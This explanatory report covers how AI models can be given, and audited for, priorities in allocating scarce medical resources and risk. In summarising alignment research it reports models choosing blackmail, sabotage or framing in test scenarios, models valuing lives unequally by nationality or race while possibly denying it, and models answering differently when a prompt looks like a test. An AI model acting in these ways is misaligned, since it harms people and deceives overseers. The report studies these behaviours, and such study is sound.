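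On the kidney data, a model that copied a random respondent each time would produce 15.7% less total welfare than the best possible model. RLHF approaches the same result when raters always answer according to their own preferences. On data from the Moral Machine, where people disagreed more, the loss was 41.8%. Pooling everyone's answers is therefore a less serious mistake for decisions about kidneys than for decisions about the Moral Machine's crashes, at least with these respondents.

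The detailed results on harm floors come from a different dataset, in which 2,387 people compared chatbot answers. Without floors, some of these people were worse off than under coin tosses. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's floors were hard to meet.

### What the linear model excludes

In the basic version, each extra year of life has the same value, and the value of one feature can't depend on another. It therefore can't represent the view that waiting time should matter only when both patients would gain at least five years. A designer can often fix such problems by adding features, such as the square of the years gained or the product of two features.

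On the kidney data, adding squared terms raised the share of held-out answers the method predicted correctly from 87.8% to 89.1%. Leaving them out reduced welfare by only about 1%. But in a smaller survey about where to send donated food, with 45 answers per person, adding squared terms made the predictions worse, so modeling people's values in more detail requires many more answers from each person.

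Extra features don't help with preferences about fairness between decisions. The method values a coin toss at exactly the average of its two outcomes, so it can't represent Diamond's preference for tossing a coin between equal claims. It also scores each decision separately and adds up the scores, so it can't represent the view of a respondent who would accept any single loss for a group but objects to the group losing every time. A floor for the group could meet part of that objection, but the designer would have to know to add one.

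### Fine-tuning on human decisions

The most direct way to give a language model people's priorities is to fine-tune it, or train it further, on their decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models after finding that models without this training ranked patients differently from people and rarely expressed indecision. The data came from 132 people who each chose between the two patients in 40 pairs, with patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers trained the models on 30 of each person's answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other ten.

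Before training, the models correctly predicted 54–58% of the answers, little better than guessing. After training, they predicted 69–77%. When people could also choose to toss a coin, accuracy rose from 41–46% to 56–66%.

The tuned models did not reproduce people's uncertainty well. Before training, they never chose the coin. Afterward they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. In more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin, the models did not choose it.

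This test is harsher than it looks, because the models weren't told whose answer they were predicting. Suppose that on every question a quarter of people toss a coin, and a model does so a quarter of the time. The model matches people's rate on every question, but it will miss three-quarters of their coin tosses. A fairer test would compare the rates question by question, and Dickerson and colleagues suggest that future training should aim to match the spread of people's answers.

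Fine-tuning also copies whatever the respondents value. The respondents favoured light drinkers, and the models became more inclined to do the same, but a hospital might not want drinking to count. Someone would have to filter the respondents' decisions before training, because removing one preference from a trained model is much harder than leaving it out of the data.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

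*Utility Engineering* (2025) replaces the human respondents with simulated ones. The paper found that a model's choices reveal utilities that value lives unequally, and it aims to change those utilities. The researchers wrote 12,746 questions, each asking which of two outcomes was better, drawn from a pool of 373 that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. For each question, a large language model played six American citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from census data and a randomly assigned political party. Each citizen voted, and the researchers trained a smaller model to match the vote shares. After a 4–2 vote, for example, it should pick the winner two-thirds of the time.

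The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training. This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences across hundreds of outcomes at once, without collecting answers from thousands of people.

It is much weaker evidence that the public holds the new preferences. The citizens are simulated, so their votes are one model's guesses about how such people would vote. Unlike the members of NICE's Citizens Council, they never discussed anything. Six votes are also very few. If 60% of the public supports an option, a majority of six randomly chosen people will vote against it 18% of the time, and the six will tie 28% of the time. The training method would work the same way with real votes from a properly run assembly.

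### Why narrow training may not carry over

Both experiments tested models on the kind of question used in training. The kidney test used new pairs of patients with the same three features, and the assembly's test questions reused the same outcomes. Neither result shows that a model would apply the same priorities to ventilators or road budgets.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives a reason for caution. It describes tests in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve the model's results on separate, broader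 audits.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. On the original scenarios, this worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on the broader audits. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal, and the rate of misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

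These results may not apply fully to allocating risk, because reasonable people disagree about whether to count lives or life-years, whereas blackmail is plainly wrong. They still suggest that training a model on thousands of kidney allocation decisions could teach it to answer questions about kidneys and little else. A developer could check this by training a model on kidney cases and testing it on pairs of ventilator cases where the chosen metric gives a clear answer.

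### Written principles

A developer can instead train a model on documents that state the rule and explain the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. That is a large improvement given that the training material didn't mention the test, but a hospital couldn't rely on a model that broke its rule one time in five.

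Written principles can also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them as usual. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the documents differed.

Training on a document that explains the chosen metric could help, because examples are often ambiguous. Suppose every training case favours a younger patient who is also more likely to survive. These cases are equally consistent with counting lives and with counting life-years, and a document explaining that each life counts for one might help the model learn the intended rule. The document would have to be precise, though, because "give priority to the worse off" does not specify whether γ should be ½ or 2.

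### A separate calculator

The developer can also have an ordinary program apply the metric. The language model reads the case notes and extracts the facts the program needs, such as each patient's age and chance of survival. The program then calculates a score, which the language model reports and explains. The kidney study offers some indirect support for this approach. A decision tree, a simple program that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, predicted 77.6% of the respondents' choices, slightly more than the best language model.

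| Method | Can outsiders see the weights? | How to correct them | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on decisions | Only by testing the model | Change the data and retrain | New kinds of case |
| Simulated assembly | The votes, but not how the model applies them | Repeat the votes and retrain | Simulated citizens who differ from real ones |
| Written principle | The text, but not how the model applies it | Edit the text and retrain | Vague wording and uneven application |
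| Calculator | Yes | Edit the formula | Wrong inputs, or the model not using it |

The calculator is the best choice when an agency has already settled on a metric and the decision has a fixed form, such as ranking patients for a bed. Anyone can check its arithmetic, and switching from counting lives to counting life-years takes a small edit instead of retraining. Wrong inputs can still produce wrong answers, so the system should log every input and its source so that staff can correct errors.

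Software can reject a ranking that didn't come from the calculator, but it can't detect every choice that shifts risk. For example, a ward manager might ask the model to summarise the morning's patients, and the order of the summary could affect whom a doctor sees first. The model would probably write the summary without calling the calculator, so the order would depend on the model's training.

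## Auditing the weights a model already applies

When a language model puts one patient ahead of another without a stated metric, its developer can still infer the weights it applies from its choices, as with the three safety programmes. In an audit, researchers give the model hundreds of designed choices and calculate its exchange rates, meaning how many people in one group it treats as equal to one person in another.

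### How to run an audit

The auditor should first choose which attributes to test, including some that the metrics treat differently, such as age, years left to live and disability, and some that should make no difference, such as nationality. Each case should also state the patients' chances of survival. Otherwise a model might favour a younger patient only because it predicts that patient will respond better to treatment, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model gives weight to youth itself.

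The auditor next writes pairs of options. Pairs that differ in one attribute show which option the model prefers, but the auditor also needs pairs that set attributes against each other. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, as most people did. The models stopped agreeing with people when the patients' ages and drinking habits differed too.

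An auditor should present each pair of options in both orders and in several wordings. *Utility Engineering*, the 2025 study that trained a model on a simulated citizens' assembly, also measured the values that models already had. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two options, it tended to answer "A" whichever option that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split. Because this averaging made the models' other choices easier to predict, *Utility Engineering* interprets the habit as a way of expressing indifference. That is plausible, but a model that ignored the content of the options would produce the same pattern. An auditor can check whether the model is indifferent by also allowing "equal" and "choose at random" as answers.

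The auditor then fits a choice model, a formula that predicts the answers from the differences between the options. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They labelled each recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Their formula is

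**log-odds of choosing the first = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄**

where each Δ is the first recommendation's label minus the second's, and each *w* is the weight that best explains the answers. (The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of choosing the first option divided by the chance of choosing the second.) They fitted the formula to 12 language models and 25 US physicians. For ten of the models and for the physicians as a group, they could rule out equal weights on the four values.

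The labels are the weakest part of this method. When other physicians labelled the same cases, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. Ages and numbers of people are easier to audit because nobody has to interpret them, and including the number of people lets the auditor convert the weights into exchange rates.

### One 55-year-old against several 75-year-olds

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether to save one 55-year-old, who would live another 30 years, or *n* 75-year-olds, who would live another ten years each. Each patient will die without treatment and survive with it. As in the 12-country survey, a model that counts lives will be indifferent when *n* is 1, and a model that counts life-years will be indifferent when *n* is 3.

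Testing four values of *n* in two orders and five wordings, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 400 questions. The table gives hypothetical results, counting each answer of "equal" as half a choice for each side.

| Number of 75-year-olds | Share of answers in their favour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 90% |

The line that fits these answers best is

**log-odds of saving the 75-year-olds = −2.43 + 3.31 × ln *n*.**

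The model is equally likely to choose either option when the log-odds are zero, which happens when *n* is e^(2.43 ÷ 3.31), or 2.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 2.3, which excludes the values implied by counting lives and by counting life-years, as well as the survey's average of about 2.5.

However, this interval covers only the random variation from asking the same questions again. Suppose the five wordings, fitted separately, give rates of 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1. If they are a fair sample of the ways a user might put the question, the interval for the average widens to between 1.4 and 3.1, and the auditor can no longer rule out that the model is counting life-years. Repeating those five wordings thousands of times wouldn't narrow the interval much, but adding more wordings would.

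Even the narrower interval may be too wide to predict what the model will do, because it includes the rate of about 2.2 at which the programmes for the younger and disabled groups switch order in the ranking.

The auditor should also examine the "equal" answers separately. A model that counts lives should answer "equal" when *n* is 1 and save the larger group whenever *n* is higher. If a model chooses a coin toss at every value of *n*, its answers match Taurek's view and it has no exchange rate. Had the auditor forced it to pick a side, its answers might have looked like random errors.

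A count of life-years and the square-root formula for fair innings give almost the same rate in this comparison, so the auditor can't use it alone to tell them apart. The auditor could add a pair in which the 55-year-old and a single 75-year-old would both live ten more years. The square-root formula values the younger patient's gain about 15% more, a difference small enough that the auditor would need many answers to detect it.

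### Putting numbers on lives in different countries

*Utility Engineering* contains the best-known measurements of this kind. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and gave each outcome a utility with an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

**Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),**

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. To compare countries, they varied how many people from each one an outcome would save, and fitted a curve for each country:

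**U = a × ln(number of people) + b.**

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their curves are equally high. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. About ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

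The size of these rates depends heavily on *a*, which measures how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of people saved. Suppose the curves have the same slope and equal spreads, and a model would save one Japanese person over one American 72% of the time. If it would save ten people over one from the same country 99% of the time, its exchange rate is about 1.8. If it would save the ten only 72% of the time, the rate is 10. A high rate may therefore mean that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, so the auditor should report this effect separately from the model's preference between countries.

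An independent follow-up in October 2025 used a similar method on newer models and found large differences by race. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people's lives only about a twentieth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people's lives an eighth as much as Black people's. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that came close to treating everyone equally by race and sex. In a comparison of immigrant groups, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" near the bottom. Since both phrases describe the same people, the model was responding at least partly to the tone of the label.

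### How wording and reasoning change the rates

The strongest objection to the country results is that the models may not have understood the question as a choice between lives. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news. Hearing that an American has been saved from malaria is partly bad news, because it means that someone in the United States caught a disease that is rare there. A preference for the news from Nigeria would then be little evidence of how the model values either life.

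A critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with the researchers' code, then changed the wording so that each option also stated who would die.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist's life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The order stayed the same, but the rates moved much closer to 1. One of the original researchers replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world, not mutually exclusive rescues, but agreed that the paper should have made this clearer. The researcher also reported that letting models reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1.

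The researchers had tested other changes themselves. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put the questions after long passages of computer code, and the models' utilities stayed much the same each time. These checks show that the results were not a quirk of punctuation or language. They don't address the critic's objection, because none of them changed what would happen to the people in the option the model rejected.

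The wording that explicitly mentions deaths is a better guide for allocating risk, since a patient who doesn't get the liver may die. A rate of 1.7 would still be unacceptable in a system that ranked patients. But an official who read only that ten American lives equal one Japanese life would badly overestimate how strongly nationality might affect a real decision, at least for this model.

A single rate may not describe one model across all its uses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context, and therefore fits a separate set of utilities for each context. An audit should therefore use the same system prompt, type of record and reasoning settings that the hospital or agency will use. If a hospital turns off reasoning to save time, reassuring results from an audit with reasoning on may not apply.

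Wording also affects people, so an auditor who wants to compare a model with the public should test both with the same variations in wording. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people responded most to wording that stressed relationships and least to wording that stressed consequences, while most models responded most to the wording that stressed consequences. A single wording could make a model seem closer to public opinion, or further from it, than it usually is.

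Auditors can measure weights on money and time in a similar way. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) looked at how much compensation models give as appropriate for a one-hour delay in different countries. The amounts varied between models, and some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. Some difference between countries is reasonable because wages and the costs of delay differ, but it could change who bears risk. In the example of overtaking a cyclist, valuing the passenger's time at $40 an hour instead of $20 would double the value of a statistical life above which the car should hang back, from about $28 million to $56 million.

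### Kidney choices and the loss of disagreement

Exchange rates describe a model's average answer, but how much its answers vary also matters. Before any fine-tuning, Dickerson and colleagues gave models 14 choices between kidney patients, repeated each choice 60 times, and compared the results with the answers of people who had faced the same choices. People went against the majority's choice 17% of the time, while a single model went against its own usual choice only 0.2% to 6% of the time.

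The 17% comes from different people disagreeing, whereas asking one model again is more like asking one person again, so the two aren't quite comparable. Boerstler and colleagues' repeated survey, in which individuals changed up to 18% of their answers on controversial kidney cases, is a closer match. The models therefore seem at least as consistent as one person and much more uniform than a group.

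A consistent rule has the advantage that a patient's treatment doesn't depend on which doctor is on duty, but if many hospitals use the same model, the same kind of patient loses every time. Suppose 70% of doctors would treat patient A and 30% would treat patient B when only one can be treated. If different doctors decided 1,000 such cases, patients like B would be treated about 300 times, whereas a model that always chose patients like A would never choose them.

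The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study disagreed even more than this example assumes. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither recommendation had more than 70% support. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and models were no less consistent where physicians were more divided. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the individual physicians' priorities. A hospital could therefore choose a model whose priorities are normal for a doctor and still lose the variety of judgement among its physicians.

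### Judging patients responsible but choosing at random

A model's judgments about the facts of a case can match people's even when its allocations differ. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) adapted earlier surveys in which two patients, A and B, need the same kidney. Only B has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

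People and the models rated patient B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour almost identically, at averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to patient A, while most of the models chose at random nearly every time. Models with reasoning chose patient A in 9.4% of their answers, and models without it in 24.7%. The models also agreed more strongly that deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people).

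Hosseini and colleagues call this difference the judgment-consequence gap. In their written reasoning, the models usually noted that patient B was responsible, then disregarded this for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. The result also held when the researchers asked only about the allocation, so the questions about responsibility had not caused it.

Patient B's knowledge of the risks also affected the models' choices more than people's. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to patient A 37.4% of the time if patient B had known the risks, but 12.6% of the time if patient B had no easy way to find out. People's answers hardly changed. The models' response seems easier to defend, since it is harder to blame someone for a risk they could not easily have known about.

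These results appear to conflict with those of Dickerson and colleagues, whose models rarely chose to toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues changed the wording from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" and got the same result, so the phrase doesn't explain the difference, which they attribute to the design of the cases. Their two patients were identical apart from the harmful behaviour, which had no effect on how well the transplant would work. In the earlier study the patients could differ in age and other respects, which gave the models something else to base a choice on. An auditor who tested only one kind of case could conclude either that models never randomise or that they nearly always do.

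A hospital may prefer the models' answers to the public's, so a gap between the two isn't necessarily a fault. The hospital would still want to know about the gap, because a doctor who sees a model describe a patient as responsible might wrongly assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

### Why one benchmark finds output and another finds equality

Two larger studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about what models value when resources are scarce. In the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, a model hands out work to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of differing ability. Work counts as welfare, so a recipient that gets more tasks is better off. After each task, the model sees the running return, which is the number of successes divided by the cost, and a measure of equality. The final score is

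**(1 − Gini coefficient) × return,**

where the Gini coefficient is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 if a single recipient gets them all.

The 20 models had equality scores (1 minus the Gini coefficient) between 0.42 and 0.64. Giving half the recipients equal amounts of work and the other half none would score 0.5. Handing out tasks at random scored 0.82.

The researchers conclude that most models favour output over equality, but the models were not especially good at producing output. Their returns ranged from 35 to 69, compared with 122 for a simple rule that kept choosing among the recipients with the best record so far. Random allocation beat 15 of the 20 models on the combined score. Some of the inequality may therefore come from poor judgement about which recipients were best, rather than a willingness to give up equality for output. The models also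 had access to only the last three rounds of history, which may have made it harder to notice who had been left out.

The other study, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on 208 cases about patients with rare diseases, each with two defensible actions that favoured different values. Every model put justice ahead of the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm and the patient's autonomy. In most cases the models treated justice as dividing resources equally, and gave much less weight to who needed them most.

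GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in both studies, so a different choice of models can't be the whole explanation. The tasks differ in several ways that could produce the conflict:

- **Who receives the resource.** Leaving a piece of software without work harms nobody, but leaving a patient without treatment does.
- **What the model sees.** The leaderboard shows the return after every task, which invites the model to improve it. The rare-disease cases give no running score.
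- **How many choices there are.** Giving the next task to the best worker looks sensible each time, and the inequality builds up over dozens of rounds. In a single case about two patients, the unequal treatment is obvious at once.
- **Who is supposed to be deciding.** A committee made the decision in about 60% of the rare-disease cases where the researchers could identify a decision-maker. Models favoured justice in these cases, but shifted towards the patient's benefit when clinicians were deciding and towards autonomy when patients were.

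The last explanation has direct evidence, since Zhao and colleagues found the shift within their own cases. The leaderboard provides some evidence too, because its models allocated less equally when the researchers limited the length of their answers, and more equally when threatened or offered rewards. The other explanations are guesses, which researchers could test by giving the same model the same allocation problem twice, once with patients as recipients and once with software.

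Neither study measures how much output a model will give up for equality. A model that gives up one success in ten to share the work evenly would run a health service very differently from one that gives up half, though both favor equality. For a safety budget, the auditor should vary how many extra deaths would result from an equal division and find the point at which the model stops choosing it.

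### Changing one fact in a triage case

A counterfactual audit changes one fact about a person and checks whether the system's decision changes. Emergency triage suits this kind of audit because hospitals already record each patient's urgency as a number. The Emergency Severity Index, which many US hospitals use, runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on 352 records of children's emergency visits. They asked for a triage score, then added a single statement, such as that the family had no insurance or needed an interpreter, and asked again. They told the models in the prompt to ignore such facts, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, still changed its score in 16.0% of comparisons. A version they had fine-tuned on triage cases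 did so in 5.3%. Neither larger models nor models built for medicine were reliably more stable.

The share of scores that change doesn't show whether a group is worse off. If mentioning a lack of insurance made 8% of children look more urgent and another 8% less urgent, 16% of scores would change with no disadvantage on average. If all 16% looked less urgent, uninsured children would wait longer. Aljohani and colleagues therefore count the two directions separately. Adding a neutral sentence as a placebo would also help, because a model may change its score in response to any extra text. Some of the facts the study added, such as arriving by ambulance, can carry real medical information, so a changed score isn't always a mistake.

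*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) used a model to audit human decisions. The researchers trained it to reproduce the triage scores from more than 140,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, then had another model rewrite each test record with the patient's sex reversed. Reversing the sex changed the first model's score in 8.4% of cases. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent score (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). In a set of American records, the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

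In Bordeaux, the model rated the female version less urgent in about 4.7% of pairs and the male version less urgent in about 3.7%, so most of the changes cancelled out. The average difference was about a hundredth of a level, which is too small to matter for any one patient, though a consistent difference could add up across a health system. The researchers present the difference as a reason to investigate, since their model learned from written records and had no access to what nurses saw at the bedside.

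The edits also need care. In one check, the researchers changed only the cues to sex in the written notes, and the patient tended to look more urgent after the rewrite whether the change was from male to female or female to male. A bias against one sex can't easily explain that, so the rewriting itself may have affected the score.

Hospitals may also split a decision between several AI agents, with one agent checking the others. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (Arslan, 2026) simulated this with GPT-4o-mini, using pairs of patients who were identical except for one fact such as nationality or religion. The two patients got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs when one agent did everything and in 6.1% when nine agents shared the work, a difference that chance could easily explain. Chance may also have caused some of the different outcomes within pairs,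 for instance if one patient took the last bed. A control group of completely identical pairs would measure how often this happens.

The separate checkers helped catch unequal treatment, provided they had time. With nine agents, they missed 18.4% of the unequal outcomes when they could review every case and 43.8% when they could review only one case per round. Under that limit, they judged the cases they saw about as well, but they saw only 65.6% of the unequal outcomes. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first raised this share to 91.7% without any extra reviews.

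### What an audit can miss

Most of these studies test hypothetical choices, and a model may act differently when its choice has effects. *Utility Engineering* went a little further by using open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests the utilities have some predictive value, but there were many exceptions, and the choices were still hypothetical. An agency could get better evidence by running a system alongside its staff for a few months, recording what the system would have done with each real case, and comparing the weights implied by those decisions with the weights from the audit.

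A model may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. A question with two short options and an instruction to answer "A" or "B" looks like a questionnaire, and a model that has learned to answer fairness questionnaires could give equal treatment only there. Auditors can make this less likely by hiding the comparison in ordinary work. They could ask the model to summarise each of two sets of morning notes that differ only in one patient's nationality, then check whether that patient appears lower in one summary than in the other. If the exchange rate from the summaries differs from the one in the questionnaire, the summaries better predict what will happen on the ward.

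Finally, a system can pass every counterfactual test and still serve one group worse. Suppose a triage model gives the same score whether or not the record mentions an interpreter. Patients who need one may still have shorter and vaguer notes because they had trouble explaining their symptoms. As a result, the model might wrongly send 15% of urgent patients in this group to wait, compared with 5% of other urgent patients.

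To find this kind of harm, the auditor has to compare error rates between groups, which requires knowing which patients were actually urgent. The nurses' scores are a poor standard if they contain the bias the auditor is looking for. Later events, such as admission to intensive care within a day, are usually better, although they also depend on how doctors treated each patient after triage.
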